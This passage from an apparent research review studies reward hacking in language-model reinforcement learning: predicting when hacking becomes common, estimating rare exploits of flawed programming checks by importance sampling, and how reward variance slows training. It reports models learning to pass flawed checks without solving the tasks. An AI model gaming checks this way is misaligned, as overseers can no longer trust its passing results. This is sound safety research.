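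This is encouraging evidence that measurements made before training can predict something useful, although the patterns were known in advance and the experimenters had made them common. The prediction also covers only the first exploit. In four of six further runs that began with only two planted patterns, the judge accepted the first winner less often than the other pattern. The other pattern later displaced the winner in three of those four, even though its exposure before training was lower than that of any first winner in the main runs. Advantages explain the change. Early on, both patterns compete with ordinary answers, which the judge often rejects. Only after the first exploit fills most of each group does a rival's gain depend on whether the judge accepts it more often than that exploit.

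The initial rate of hacking is not enough to predict when hacking will become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step on which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem, and between repeated runs with identical settings. More rollouts per problem brought an earlier onset, probably because the model found rare exploits sooner. Sampling more rollouts to measure the proxy gradient accurately may therefore bring on hacking sooner if those rollouts are also used in the update.

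Their simulator predicts onset without computing gradients of the language model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and it learns from earlier runs how a reward for one behaviour on one problem changes behaviour on the others. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with a relative error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. The simulator needs completed runs in the same environment and a detector that recognises the hack, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

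### Estimating rare exploits early

The research group EleutherAI tried to measure exploits while they were still too rare to sample reliably. Its method, importance sampling, starts the model's reasoning with a few words that make an exploit more likely, then lets the model continue. Each resulting exploit is weighted by the probability that the model would write that opening itself, divided by the probability that the source of the openings would write it. In principle, the weighted average is the rate at which the model would produce the exploit without the supplied openings.

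Good openings must lead to exploits and sound like something the model would write. To get them, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without the reasoning, then collected the reasoning the copy produced. They tested the method on a 20-billion-parameter model as it learned to exploit flawed checks on programming problems. They trained it on examples of exploits because reinforcement learning would have been slower and less predictable. The table compares the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

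| Checkpoint | Estimated exploits per million responses | Measured exploits per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of about 600 to 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. By checkpoint 76, the estimate exceeded a million per million, which is impossible for a true rate but can happen when a few samples have very large weights.

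The early errors occurred because openings about cheating missed how most early exploits arose. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 per cent of the exploits came from reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Most of these looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that wrongly passed the check. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7 per cent of the exploits came from reasoning without such words.

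The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Their slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated 6 cases in which an exploit later became common from 10 in which it did not. But 8 of those 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly distinguished one kind of training from another. EleutherAI acknowledges this and adds that a real run could produce exploits that nobody has prepared to monitor.

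The exploits in the test also differed in type from those in the training examples, yet they became common. Because the parameters are shared, learning one exploit can make another more likely before the model has ever produced it. A gradient term for the first exploit can therefore add a risk that does not appear in any sampled output. Asking the model about its evaluator might reveal some of that risk. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes such a probe and reports that, in one environment, visible hacking appeared only once the model also showed a measurable understanding of its evaluator.

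### Steps that do harm now and help later

A cautious trainer might respond to these risks by blocking every step that conflicts with the intended gradient. This can prevent some improvements, because training sometimes makes a model worse before making it better.

The helpful reward errors from the background section can work this way. A proxy that scores a mediocre but common output too low keeps the model from getting stuck on it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

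In one experiment, the true reward was 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest, and the proxy changed the 0.8 to −1. Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 1 per cent, the mediocre one with 30 per cent, and 69 bad ones with 1 per cent each. The cosine between the proxy gradient and the true gradient is then −0.24, so a veto would block the first step. Without a veto, the average true reward falls from −0.44 to just below −0.5 and then climbs towards 1. The decline lasts roughly two thirds of the time the best output takes to reach 90 per cent.

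A trainer who saw only the cosine, or only the falling true reward, could not distinguish this run from one that was learning an exploit. In this run, unlike the other, the proxy still gives its highest score to the best output, but the trainer has to know that independently. This may be hard to know for a language model, because the best output may be one that nobody has written yet.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once. Their proxy gave half the reward for each instruction followed. When the model started out much better at one instruction, this partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, whereas an all-or-nothing reward, given only for following both, could teach it both. But partial credit worked well when the model followed both instructions about equally often at the start, and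 in some other runs it succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

A reward can also rank every output correctly and still train the model slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, which means that the outputs the model tends to produce for a prompt receive similar rewards. They prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long.

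They tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One training reward ranked outputs in the same order as the true reward but compressed the differences between their scores. Others were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of preference data. The table shows four of the rewards, with accuracy measured on pairs of the model's own outputs.

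| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on existing outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. Across this small set of rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. The gains from the proxies levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

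Low reward variance makes the gradient smaller, but the cosine ignores gradient size. Ranking these rewards by the cosine between their gradients and the intended gradient would probably place the compressed reward near the top, even though less accurate rewards were improving the model faster. Choosing by progress in the first epoch instead could select a reward that the model would later exploit.
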